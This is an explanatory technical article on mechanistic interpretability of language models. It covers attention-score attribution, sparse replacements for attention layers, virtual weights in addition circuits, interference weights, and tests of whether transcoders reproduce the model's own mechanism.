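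Another test used a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original graph showed that the model output "B" by attending to the "B" in the question, which doesn't explain how it selected the correct option.

The new method found "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. The heads that carry "B" to the output always attend to such features somewhat, because the query side's constant term interacts with them, but they attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and, in separate runs, added them to option A or C. They report that this changed the model's answer, and they regard the result as validating the mechanism. The intervention covered every token from the text of one answer to the start of the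 next answer's text, so it doesn't show which of these tokens matters most.

It is less clear how the model determines that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features receive input from features that represent 1945 as the year the war ended and from features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

### The same features through different heads

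Kamath and colleagues also found a case in which the features alone would have been misleading. When prompted to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model outputs "Yes", but it outputs "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". Tracing backwards from either answer leads to fairly similar features on "banana", which don't clearly explain why the answers are opposite.

When the colour is yellow, the signal passes through what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, which lead to a feature for plausible properties of things. When the colour is red, it passes through discordance heads, which lead to a feature for statements that don't fit. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and the pair "red" and "banana" does the opposite.

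On the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query input to these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind also reversed the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took a stronger intervention than the opposite change with discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

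The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence in either the colour task or the arithmetic task that the model first works out the correct answer and then compares it with the one given.

### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain scores, but softmax determines the attention pattern by comparing the scores for all positions. In the invented example, "Sally" has a score of 4.2. It receives 88% of the attention if the only other position scores 2.2, but 12% if that position scores 6.2, even though the table of feature pairs for "Sally" is the same in both cases.

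A large term can also have little effect. If "Sally" scored 8.2 against 2.2, it would receive 99.8% of the attention, and removing a pair that contributes 3.0 would lower this only to 95%. Any term that adds the same amount at every position has no effect. The method gives the scores for every position, including negative terms that keep the model from attending to a token. But Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify the important terms, so someone has to find them by hand.

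*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to account for competition by applying softmax to the scores between SAE features. It classes a feature as a query specialist if, in at least one head, a few key features receive more than a set share of its attention. Features compete in this calculation, but on a real prompt the competition is between positions, each with many active features. The calculation can therefore suggest what a head is suited to match, but it can't explain the attention pattern on the Aunt Sally prompt.

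Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key transformations according to where the tokens are, so the same two features can have a large term when they are five tokens apart and a small one when they are fifty apart. This positional information is not in the residual stream, so no SAE feature represents it. Kamath and colleagues leave position out of their account of "Aunt Sally". If a text mentioned several aunts, the model might need to attend to the most recent one, and the feature pairs described so far would not explain how it does that.

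### Heads that share a job or take it over

Kamath and colleagues probably had to change so many heads on the Aunt Sally prompt because other heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start to. This is known as the hydra effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't changing, they got the same result by changing fewer than half as many heads. They treat compensation as a hypothesis and have not studied it in detail.

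Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the score for "Sally" as the next word, and a later head B adds nothing. If removing A makes B attend to "Sally" and add 1.5, the score falls by only 0.5. With B's attention pattern frozen, it falls by the full 2.0. We can freeze B's pattern to measure what A contributed, or let it change to measure how much the model depends on A.

Some heads do the same job at the same time. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a model with two identical paths, either of which is enough to produce the output. A circuit with only one of them passes a test of faithfulness, and a search for the smallest circuit will discard the other. Finding both would require removing components in combination, and 20 heads have about a million combinations.

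A head can also do several jobs. Kamath and colleagues name heads for their role on one prompt and don't expect them to have only that role elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for studying how a head behaves across varied text. It can help a researcher check whether the name "concordance head" fits what a head does on other prompts.

### The number of feature pairs

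With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself, so a single head has about 50 million terms. Kamath and colleagues therefore look only at heads with high loadings and sort their terms by size.

Without a prompt, any feature in the dictionary could pair with any other. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong, calculated tables of these pairs from the weights for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. A dictionary with 16,384 features gives about 268 million pairs per head.

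One way to reduce the number is to train features for this purpose. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning*, another LessWrong post, uses one sparse transcoder for a head's queries and another for its keys. It trains them together to reproduce the attention pattern, because training them separately would show which concepts are present on each side but not how they interact. It then learns a mask that removes as many feature pairs as possible. The post reports that the two transcoders combined reproduce attention patterns accurately with fewer features, and fewer active features, than the best residual-stream SAEs for the same layers.

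Other researchers look for a few shared dimensions instead of individual pairs. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that one part of a model writes to a token and a later head reads when it sets its attention. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the space in which a head compares queries with keys into small subspaces. In language models, they find subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, the information about which items in a text belong together, and they can calculate how much each subspace adds to an attention score. A few subspaces give a shorter explanation than thousands of feature pairs, but a subspace may combine details that separate features would distinguish.

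*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) writes an attention head as a weighted sum over pairs of features at two positions, then turns these pairs into readable rules. A typical rule has the form "if *a* appears somewhere before *b*, make this output feature more likely".

### Sparse replacements for attention layers

All of these methods analyse the original attention heads. Transcoders also leave those heads in place, so a circuit found with a CLT may cover only part of the mechanism, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) notes. The alternative is to replace the attention layers as well.

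He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of small units, of which only a few are active on any token. They call the method Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. Each unit reads one direction at the positions it attends to and writes one direction at the current position. Its activation is

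*z*(*i*) = sum over *j* of *a*(*i*, *j*) × (*v* · *x*(*j*)),

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is the unit's attention from position *i* to position *j*, and *v* is the direction it reads. Each term in the sum shows how much one earlier token contributed. Like a transcoder, Lorsa learns to predict the original layer's output, and it uses only the units with the largest activations.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
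|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | 6,144 | 32,768 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |

One of the units in Pythia repeats the word "you" by attending from a word such as "thank" to an earlier "you" that followed the same word. In the original model, two heads in the same layer share this behaviour almost equally, so inspecting either one would show only part of it. About a quarter of the units that He and colleagues trained correspond to behaviour spread over several original heads. This supports the idea that heads, like neurons, hold overlapping functions, so tracing one head at a time can miss how they work together.

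Lorsa units are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. He et al. used an automated method to score the interpretability of 100 units and 100 features per layer in Pythia. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

The units still don't fully explain where attention goes. He and colleagues wanted each unit to have its own simple QK circuit, but performance fell sharply when they reduced the number of dimensions, so they kept the original number and had groups of 64 or 128 units share a circuit. A replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original, and most of its units never become active. In 2025, they also looked for units that work together across layers, as the two kinds of head do in induction, but found none.

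He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later made some progress on this. In the conference version of the same paper, they report clean circuits in a toy transformer with both its attention and its MLPs replaced. In April 2026, OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University that includes He, applied the idea to a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Their open release combines Lorsa with transcoders, and they called the result a complete replacement model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the model's graphs have separate nodes for attention units and list the features, and pairs of features, that contribute most to each unit's attention. A user can therefore look up why a unit attended to an earlier name without first working out which heads to inspect. Neuronpedia gives no figures for how closely the replacement matches the original model, which makes these graphs hard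 to compare with CLT graphs.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer connections between positions than the original. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original. The simpler graphs describe the retrained model, which may use a different mechanism from the original GPT-2.

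## Addition and word completion read from the weights

An attribution graph describes only one prompt. Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, so if researchers could read a circuit from these weights alone, they could work it out once and apply it to any input. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on two-digit addition, which has few enough inputs to test them all.

### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers started with the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To label the features active on the equals sign, they ran all 10,000 prompts from "calc: 0+0=" to "calc: 99+99=" and plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for a final digit appears as evenly spaced stripes.

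The grid describes a feature completely on this task. With it, the researchers also found many mistakes in labels they had based only on examples of ordinary text. One feature they had labelled as sums ending in 5 responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

The graph for 36 + 59 has several parallel pathways. In the ones-digit pathway, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call "6 + 9" a lookup table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. Other pathways estimate the size of the answer. For example, a feature for adding about 36 to about 60 activates a feature for sums near 92.

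The two results, "near 92" and "ends in 5", determine the answer only when combined. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

The researchers tested the pathways by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual activations. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 also suppressed the "6 + 9" feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but it left the size estimate mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the ones digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the size features weakened the size estimate and left the ones digit alone. These results support the separation between the pathways better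 than they support any exact rule for predicting the wrong answer.

### Why the circuit needs a lookup step

A feature that detects a sum directly would make the circuit simpler, but no feature can do this in one step. Attention copies information about both numbers to the equals sign, where their contributions to a feature's input add up:

input = *u*(first number) + *v*(second number) + a constant.

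If a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then, leaving out the constant, *u*(1) + *v*(4) and *u*(2) + *v*(3) both exceed its threshold. Swapping the second numbers gives *u*(1) + *v*(3) and *u*(2) + *v*(4), which together have the same total as the original two, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. The feature is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5.

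A feature for one pair of digits avoids this problem. If the 6 and the 9 each add 1 to the feature's input and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both are present. A later feature can then combine "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other pairs to detect any sum ending in 5.

The original model's neurons face the same constraint, so the model also needs an intermediate step, though that step may not look like a table. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues criticise the lookup features as an inefficient description that misses important structure. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them. A transcoder has to split such a transformation into many narrow rules, each with its own feature.

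### One circuit for 10,000 sums

To get a general circuit, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the virtual weights between addition features. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its virtual weight to a later feature adds up everything it writes before the later feature reads:

*V*(*s*→*t*) = [sum over layers ℓ of *d*ₛ(ℓ)] · *e*ₜ,

where ℓ runs from the source's layer to the last one before the target's. This covers only the path within one token position.

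The researchers kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts. Their published map for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features, which allows at most 4.3 million pairs. The full CLT has 10 million features and nearly 50 trillion pairs.

With this restriction, the grids of the two features explained most connections. Features for adding a particular number connect to lookup features, which connect to features for sums. Sum features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup features such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". The map has the same structure as the graph for 36 + 59, but it also covers sums that nobody traced individually.

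The "6 + 9" feature also works outside explicit sums. Anthropic's researchers found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicts the final digits of the year 1995. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

The approach works much worse when it includes features from every domain. Ameisen and colleagues looked up the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. A few connected it to related features, such as one for ultimate frisbee, but many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

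They then checked which connections the 18-layer model could have used. They sampled 1,000 features from their addition graphs, calculated all the virtual weights to and from them, and recorded which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of these pairs may be active together in text outside the sample. Restricting the map to addition probably helps because it leaves out most of the unused connections.

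### Three features in two dimensions

Unused connections can be large because features share a limited number of dimensions. Suppose three early features, A, B and C, write to a two-dimensional residual stream in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later feature, X, should respond only to A, so the virtual weights from A, B and C to X would ideally be 1, 0 and 0.

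This is impossible, because a direction in a plane can't be perpendicular to both B and C unless they lie on the same line. The table shows two attempts.

| Direction that X reads | A to X | B to X | C to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 |

The second attempt removes the unwanted connection from B, but the one from C becomes as strong as the intended connection from A. If A and C are never active together, the connection from C does no harm, because X is already off whenever C is active and C only pushes it further below its threshold. Training therefore doesn't penalize the connection. Someone who saw only the weights might conclude that the model uses C to suppress X.

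The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that, in general, every feature whose direction overlaps with either end of a connection contributes to the virtual weight, in proportion to the overlap. Labelling the features perfectly wouldn't prevent this, because they would still have to share the same dimensions.

Olah and colleagues studied these interference weights in a network where they knew the intended circuit. They generated a sparse table of connections among 128 features, then trained a network to reproduce its effects using only 16 dimensions. The intended and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. In a simpler version with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they trained the network twice from different random starting points. The intended weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network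 did not predict those in the other.

For a large language model, it is impractical to compare two training runs or to remove each virtual weight in turn and measure the effect on the loss. Olah and colleagues therefore tested scores that take less compute, based on how often and how strongly a connection is active. These scores looked more promising when judged by how much of the useful effect they preserved than by how many intended weights they found. The researchers describe the work as very preliminary.

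In the same toy network, *Matryoshka attribution* scored the virtual weights with a learned method and removed the lowest-scoring ones. At some settings, the pruned network had a lower loss than the full one, so some of the removed weights were probably harmful. But interference weights still affect what a model does, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced that safety research can ignore these weights.

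### Weighting connections by use

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by combining each virtual weight with statistics from real text. Dunefsky and colleagues had already used one such average, the expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA(*i*→*j*) = *V*(*i*→*j*) × average of [*a*ᵢ if *a*ⱼ > 0, otherwise 0].

This is the average direct contribution of feature *i* to feature *j* at the same position, counting only tokens on which *j* is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues also introduced a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

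TWERA(*i*→*j*) = *V*(*i*→*j*) × average of (*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ) ÷ average of *a*ⱼ.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the target's activations on them are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The table compares three sources.

| Source | Activations | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2, 0, 2, 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| R | 0, 0, 40, 40 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

P has by far the largest virtual weight, but it is never active at the same time as the target, so both averages are zero, as the researchers wanted. When they ranked the connections of the game feature by TWERA, the feature for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top and many unrelated features disappeared. Global weights also gave readable results for a feature that detects harmful requests. Its inputs included features for many specific kinds of harm.

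R shows a problem with both averages. Its virtual weight is one eighth of Q's, but it ranks higher because it is very active whenever the target is. Ameisen and colleagues found many real connections like this, with extremely small virtual weights and high TWERA values. The average therefore removes interference but also promotes connections that would rank near the bottom by weight alone.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that TWERA values depend on the text used to collect the statistics, so they aren't determined by the weights alone. The formula also measures a contribution to the target's input without checking whether that contribution affects the model's prediction.

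### Measuring every connection in a small model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) measured the effects of virtual weights on a real language model's predictions. The model is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, which keeps the virtual weights exact. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's error as a correction.

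They wrote out a separate weight for each connection between tokens, positions in the text, features and logits. There are 5,120 input units, one for each of the 4,096 possible tokens and one for each of the 1,024 possible positions.

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logits | 21 million |
| Input to features | 21 million |
| Features to logits | 17 million |
| Input to logits through the four heads | 84 million |
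| Input to features through the four heads | 84 million |
| Pairs of inputs that set the heads' attention | 105 million |

The original model has 2.9 million parameters. The expanded version computes the same function with about 331 million weights. It is larger because every pair of units has its own weight instead of sharing the 256 dimensions.

Turner and colleagues then scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight *w* that leads directly to a token's logit,

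effectiveness = ½ *w*² × average of [*s*² *p*(1 − *p*)],

where *s* is the source's activation and *p* is the probability that the model gives the token. If *s* is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.1 scores 0.18. A larger weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores only 0.000045, because the token remains very unlikely with or without it.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse. Helpfulness identifies interference directly but takes far more computation. One weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it can take hundreds of millions of tokens to tell which effect is larger.

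### From "IN" to "utions"

In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path, the attention heads and the MLP each give their highest score to a different wrong token (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"). The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly highly.

The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight is not evidence that the model learned to join these fragments. Every time this connection makes "utions" more likely, it takes probability away from the correct token. The connection exists because the directions for 4,096 tokens have to fit into 256 dimensions, so most of them overlap.

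The weight has little harmful effect, because other paths lower the score for "utions". Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the strongest connections from "IN". When the researchers ranked the connections by effectiveness instead, "T" came first and "E" second, followed by other plausible capital letters and fragments.

This example is strong evidence that trained language models contain interference weights, because both ends of the connection are tokens rather than learned features that the researchers could have mislabelled.

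Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the tokens that make up Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful connections remain among the helpful ones.

Weights can also be misleading because they cancel out. Another feature is active mainly on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but they are poor evidence that it tracks position, because a second set of position inputs arrives through attention and almost exactly offsets them. The connections with the highest effectiveness show what the feature does. Inputs through attention indicate that the text is code, and strong negative weights from spaces and other whitespace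 keep the feature off until a line break appears.

### Too many helpful weights

If most of the 331 million weights were interference, removing them should leave a small, readable model. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order of increasing effectiveness and tested the model on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
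|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing 70% of the virtual weights has little effect. It raises the loss by 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% lowers that probability by about 7% and still leaves 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1%, which roughly matches the original model's parameter count, sharply reduces performance.

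A better score would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful weights still made up tens of percent of the sample. That amounts to tens of millions of weights in a single-layer model.

Most of these weights contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of them, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% provide 99%. The smaller set would be much closer to the size of the original. However, the estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. Finding the smaller set would also require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million weights.

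Turner and colleagues think the problem is the basis, the set of units between which they measured connections. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose a model has learned that any of 1,000 tokens that end words can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin them. This rule takes a million weights between tokens, but only 2,001 if the model has one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word".

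This explanation is plausible, and their transcoder did contain several features with mixed meanings. But they haven't found a better basis, and their measurements would look much the same if the model's computation needed many connections. The loss was also still falling when training ended, so the proportions might differ in a fully trained model.

Another option is to decompose the model's weights instead of connecting features found in its activations. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has tested whether this separates intended connections from interference in cases where the intended connections are already known.

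### Training features to have few connections

Researchers can also train for sparse connections instead of removing weights afterwards. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025) trains CLTs and attention SAEs for Pythia-70M with a learned switch on every virtual weight. Each switch is either on or off for all prompts, and a training penalty favors turning most of them off. Each feature then receives input from a limited set of earlier features.

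The training uses two versions of the network. One reads the original model's activations, as an ordinary CLT does. The other, sparse version computes its features from earlier features, using only the connections that are switched on. Extra loss terms keep the two versions close, which makes it harder for the sparse version to learn a completely different mechanism. The sparse version still takes the attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model, and each of its features still has a direct connection to the residual stream at the start of the model.

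The sparse version reconstructed activations more accurately when it had more connections, as expected. With about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections were interpretable, but Drori doubts that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs would have. Drori expects clear gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

Reconstruction was poor even without the sparse connections, partly because many features stopped activating during training. Memory is another obstacle, because two dictionaries with 10,000 features each have 100 million possible connections, and the number of pairs of dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers.

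Feature splitting makes it harder to keep connections sparse. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection from each. The one-layer model has a similar problem with word endings, and in both cases a broader unit could replace many connections.

Comparing such methods requires a measure of how sparse the connections are. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs in small language models, warns that the two obvious measures can mislead. The proportion of connections in use falls when inactive features are added, even though the circuit is no simpler, and the number of connections favours small dictionaries in which everything is connected. The paper also introduces Staircase SAEs, which make earlier features available to all later layers so that those layers don't have to relearn features that pass through unchanged.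 In these SAEs, 55–75% of the active features at a given layer came from earlier layers.

### Connections that keep features off

A more basic fault is that statistics about which features are active together miss successful inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people suppress the "can't answer" features, which are active by default when a user asks a question.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 0 and receives 5 from the features that switch it on by default. A "known name" feature has activation 3 and a virtual weight of −2 to it, so it contributes −6. The total input is 5 − 6 = −1, which is below the threshold, so the "can't answer" feature is off. The two features are never active together, so ERA and TWERA both score the connection as zero, the same as an unused connection.

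If the virtual weight were −1, the total would be 2 and the "can't answer" feature would remain weakly active, so the connection would get a negative score. These averages can therefore reveal partial inhibition but not complete inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues caution that large negative weights may look unused because they prevent the target from ever becoming active.

Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the target's activation would be without the connection. In the example, it would be 5 instead of 0, so the connection has an effect of −5. This let them detect the negative weights from whitespace in the line-break feature. Drori's learned switches can also preserve inhibitory connections, because the switches don't depend on the two features being active together. Neither method has been shown to work on a model as large as Haiku.

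For Haiku, Anthropic's researchers relied on comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin to know that they should include the "can't answer" features when tracing the Jordan prompt. They found negative edges to those features from the features for known names and answers. Activating the known-name and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport. This supports the explanation that they inhibit the "can't answer" features, although the changes had to be large compared with normal activations.

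Ameisen and colleagues instead suggest looking for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were removed, which doesn't require a second prompt. In the example, removing the "known name" feature would raise the "can't answer" feature's input from −1 to 5, so the search would find it. But if a "known answer" feature also contributed −6, removing only one of the two would leave the input at −1, and the search would miss the "can't answer" feature.

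## Testing whether the traced mechanism is the model's own

Most of the maps so far are made of units that researchers trained separately from the model. A transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately but compute it differently. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a described mechanism matches the one the model uses. Marks and colleagues instead used "faithfulness" to mean the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces.

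*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to calling a CLT faithful because its outputs match the original model's. This criterion can't distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same outputs on every test, so a CLT could meet it even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish reconstruction, how closely a transcoder's output matches that of the MLP it imitates, from replacement, how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's when transcoders replace the MLPs. In their tests, transcoders reconstructed about as well as alternatives built from neurons but changed the predictions considerably more. Shabalin and Piotrowski also want a change inside the replacement model to have the same effect as the same change in the original, which tests the mechanism as well as the output.

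### Three maps of one comparison

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with two digits, and it gives higher probability to numbers above 11. Three groups of researchers have mapped how it does this, each using different units of analysis.

Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien made the first map in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), using the model's own attention heads and MLPs. Heads carry the starting year to the last position, where neurons in late MLP layers lower the scores of earlier years and raise the scores of later ones.

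Dunefsky and colleagues studied one of these MLPs, in layer 10, using a transcoder trained only on that layer. They worked out which starting years activate each feature through the attention head that carries the year, and which final years the feature promotes. The main features again promote final years later than the starting years that activate them.

The third map, from Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, uses a CLT with 589,824 features. The researchers drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs. They then ran about 100 prompts with different starting years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every final year.

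| Feature | Starting years that activate it | Final years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Almost any | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers, whether or not they are later |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

All three maps have late units that promote later years, and the CLT's graph also runs from the starting year to the last position. But the CLT splits the computation among its features differently. Hanna and colleagues' neurons adjust their output to the starting year over a wide range. Feature 425104 mostly ignores the starting year and can promote 62 even when the starting year is 90, while feature 349410 looks like a single entry in a lookup table.

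Some of these differences probably come from the method. Goodfire selected features using one prompt, which favours features that are specific to 11, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Sparsity can also produce narrow features, as a smaller version of the task shows. In this version, the starting year is 1, 2 or 3 and the final year can be 2, 3 or 4. The table gives two sets of features that produce identical outputs.

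| Starting year | Final years to promote | Active features, narrow set | Active features, broad set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | N1 | B2, B3, B4 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | N2 | B3, B4 |
| 3 | 4 | N3 | B4 |

Each narrow feature is active for one starting year and promotes every later year. Each broad feature promotes one final year and is active for every earlier starting year. The narrow set needs one active feature per prompt and the broad set needs two on average, so a sparsity penalty favours the narrow set even if the model works like the broad one. B4 is active for every starting year, so anyone who examined it alone would conclude, as with feature 425104, that it does not depend on the input.

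This doesn't account for the parity feature, 399423, which had the sixth-strongest edge to the output "20". It is also active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". It may be a real influence on GPT-2's choice that the study of neurons missed, or it may be a product of the CLT. Removing its contribution from GPT-2 itself would help show which, but Goodfire reports no such test. The comparison also covers only features at the last position, so it doesn't check the first map's account of the attention heads.

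### Memorising what the model computes

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) built a small case in which a transcoder demonstrably learns the wrong mechanism. He argues that researchers took on a new risk when they moved from SAEs to transcoders, because a transcoder models a computation and can get it wrong. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, so a poor set of features makes the description awkward but doesn't misstate a computation.

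The original model in his example replaces every number in its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU units per number are enough:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

The training inputs are lists of numbers, most of them zero and the rest random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the two units per number that the original uses.

Olah then made one input, *p*, appear repeatedly in the training data. It has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. With *p* making up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature of the form

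*p* × ReLU(λ *p* · *x* − *b*),

where λ and *b* are constants. This feature recognises *p* and outputs a copy of it. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they were no longer active on *p*. The output on *p* is still correct, but it now takes one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Nothing in the original model treats *p* as special.

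The two mechanisms produce different outputs once the input changes. Suppose λ = 1, *b* = 2, and the ordinary features stay off.

| First three inputs | Original model | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

In the original, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each of the three outputs depends on all three inputs, so an attribution graph would show connections that the original doesn't have. How much the transcoder memorised depended on the product of *p*'s frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

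Olah's proposed remedy compares these dependencies during training. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At *p*, the relevant part of the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature fills the whole block with ones. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians. Calculating them in full would take too much computation for a real model, so he compares their effects on random vectors *v*:

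average over *v* of |*J*(original) *v* − *J*(transcoder) *v*|².

This removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder could evade the penalty by using barely active features with very large weights. A perfect match may also be undesirable. In a model with superposition, one feature can be spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, so the Jacobian includes small effects that a good description should leave out. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and the demonstration covers only one layer.

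He also gives a reason to expect such errors to be limited in practice. Researchers train transcoders to match the model after every layer, which leaves little room for a different algorithm. Similarly, two sorting programs would have little room to use different algorithms if their memory had to match after every operation. Many transcoder features also resemble single neurons of the original MLP, which further limits how much the transcoder can differ from the model. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this argument, because a feature from one layer can supply another layer's output.

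### The disputed steps from Copenhagen to Denmark

For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders give a graph with a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features and a loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features, while the CLT's graph has neither.

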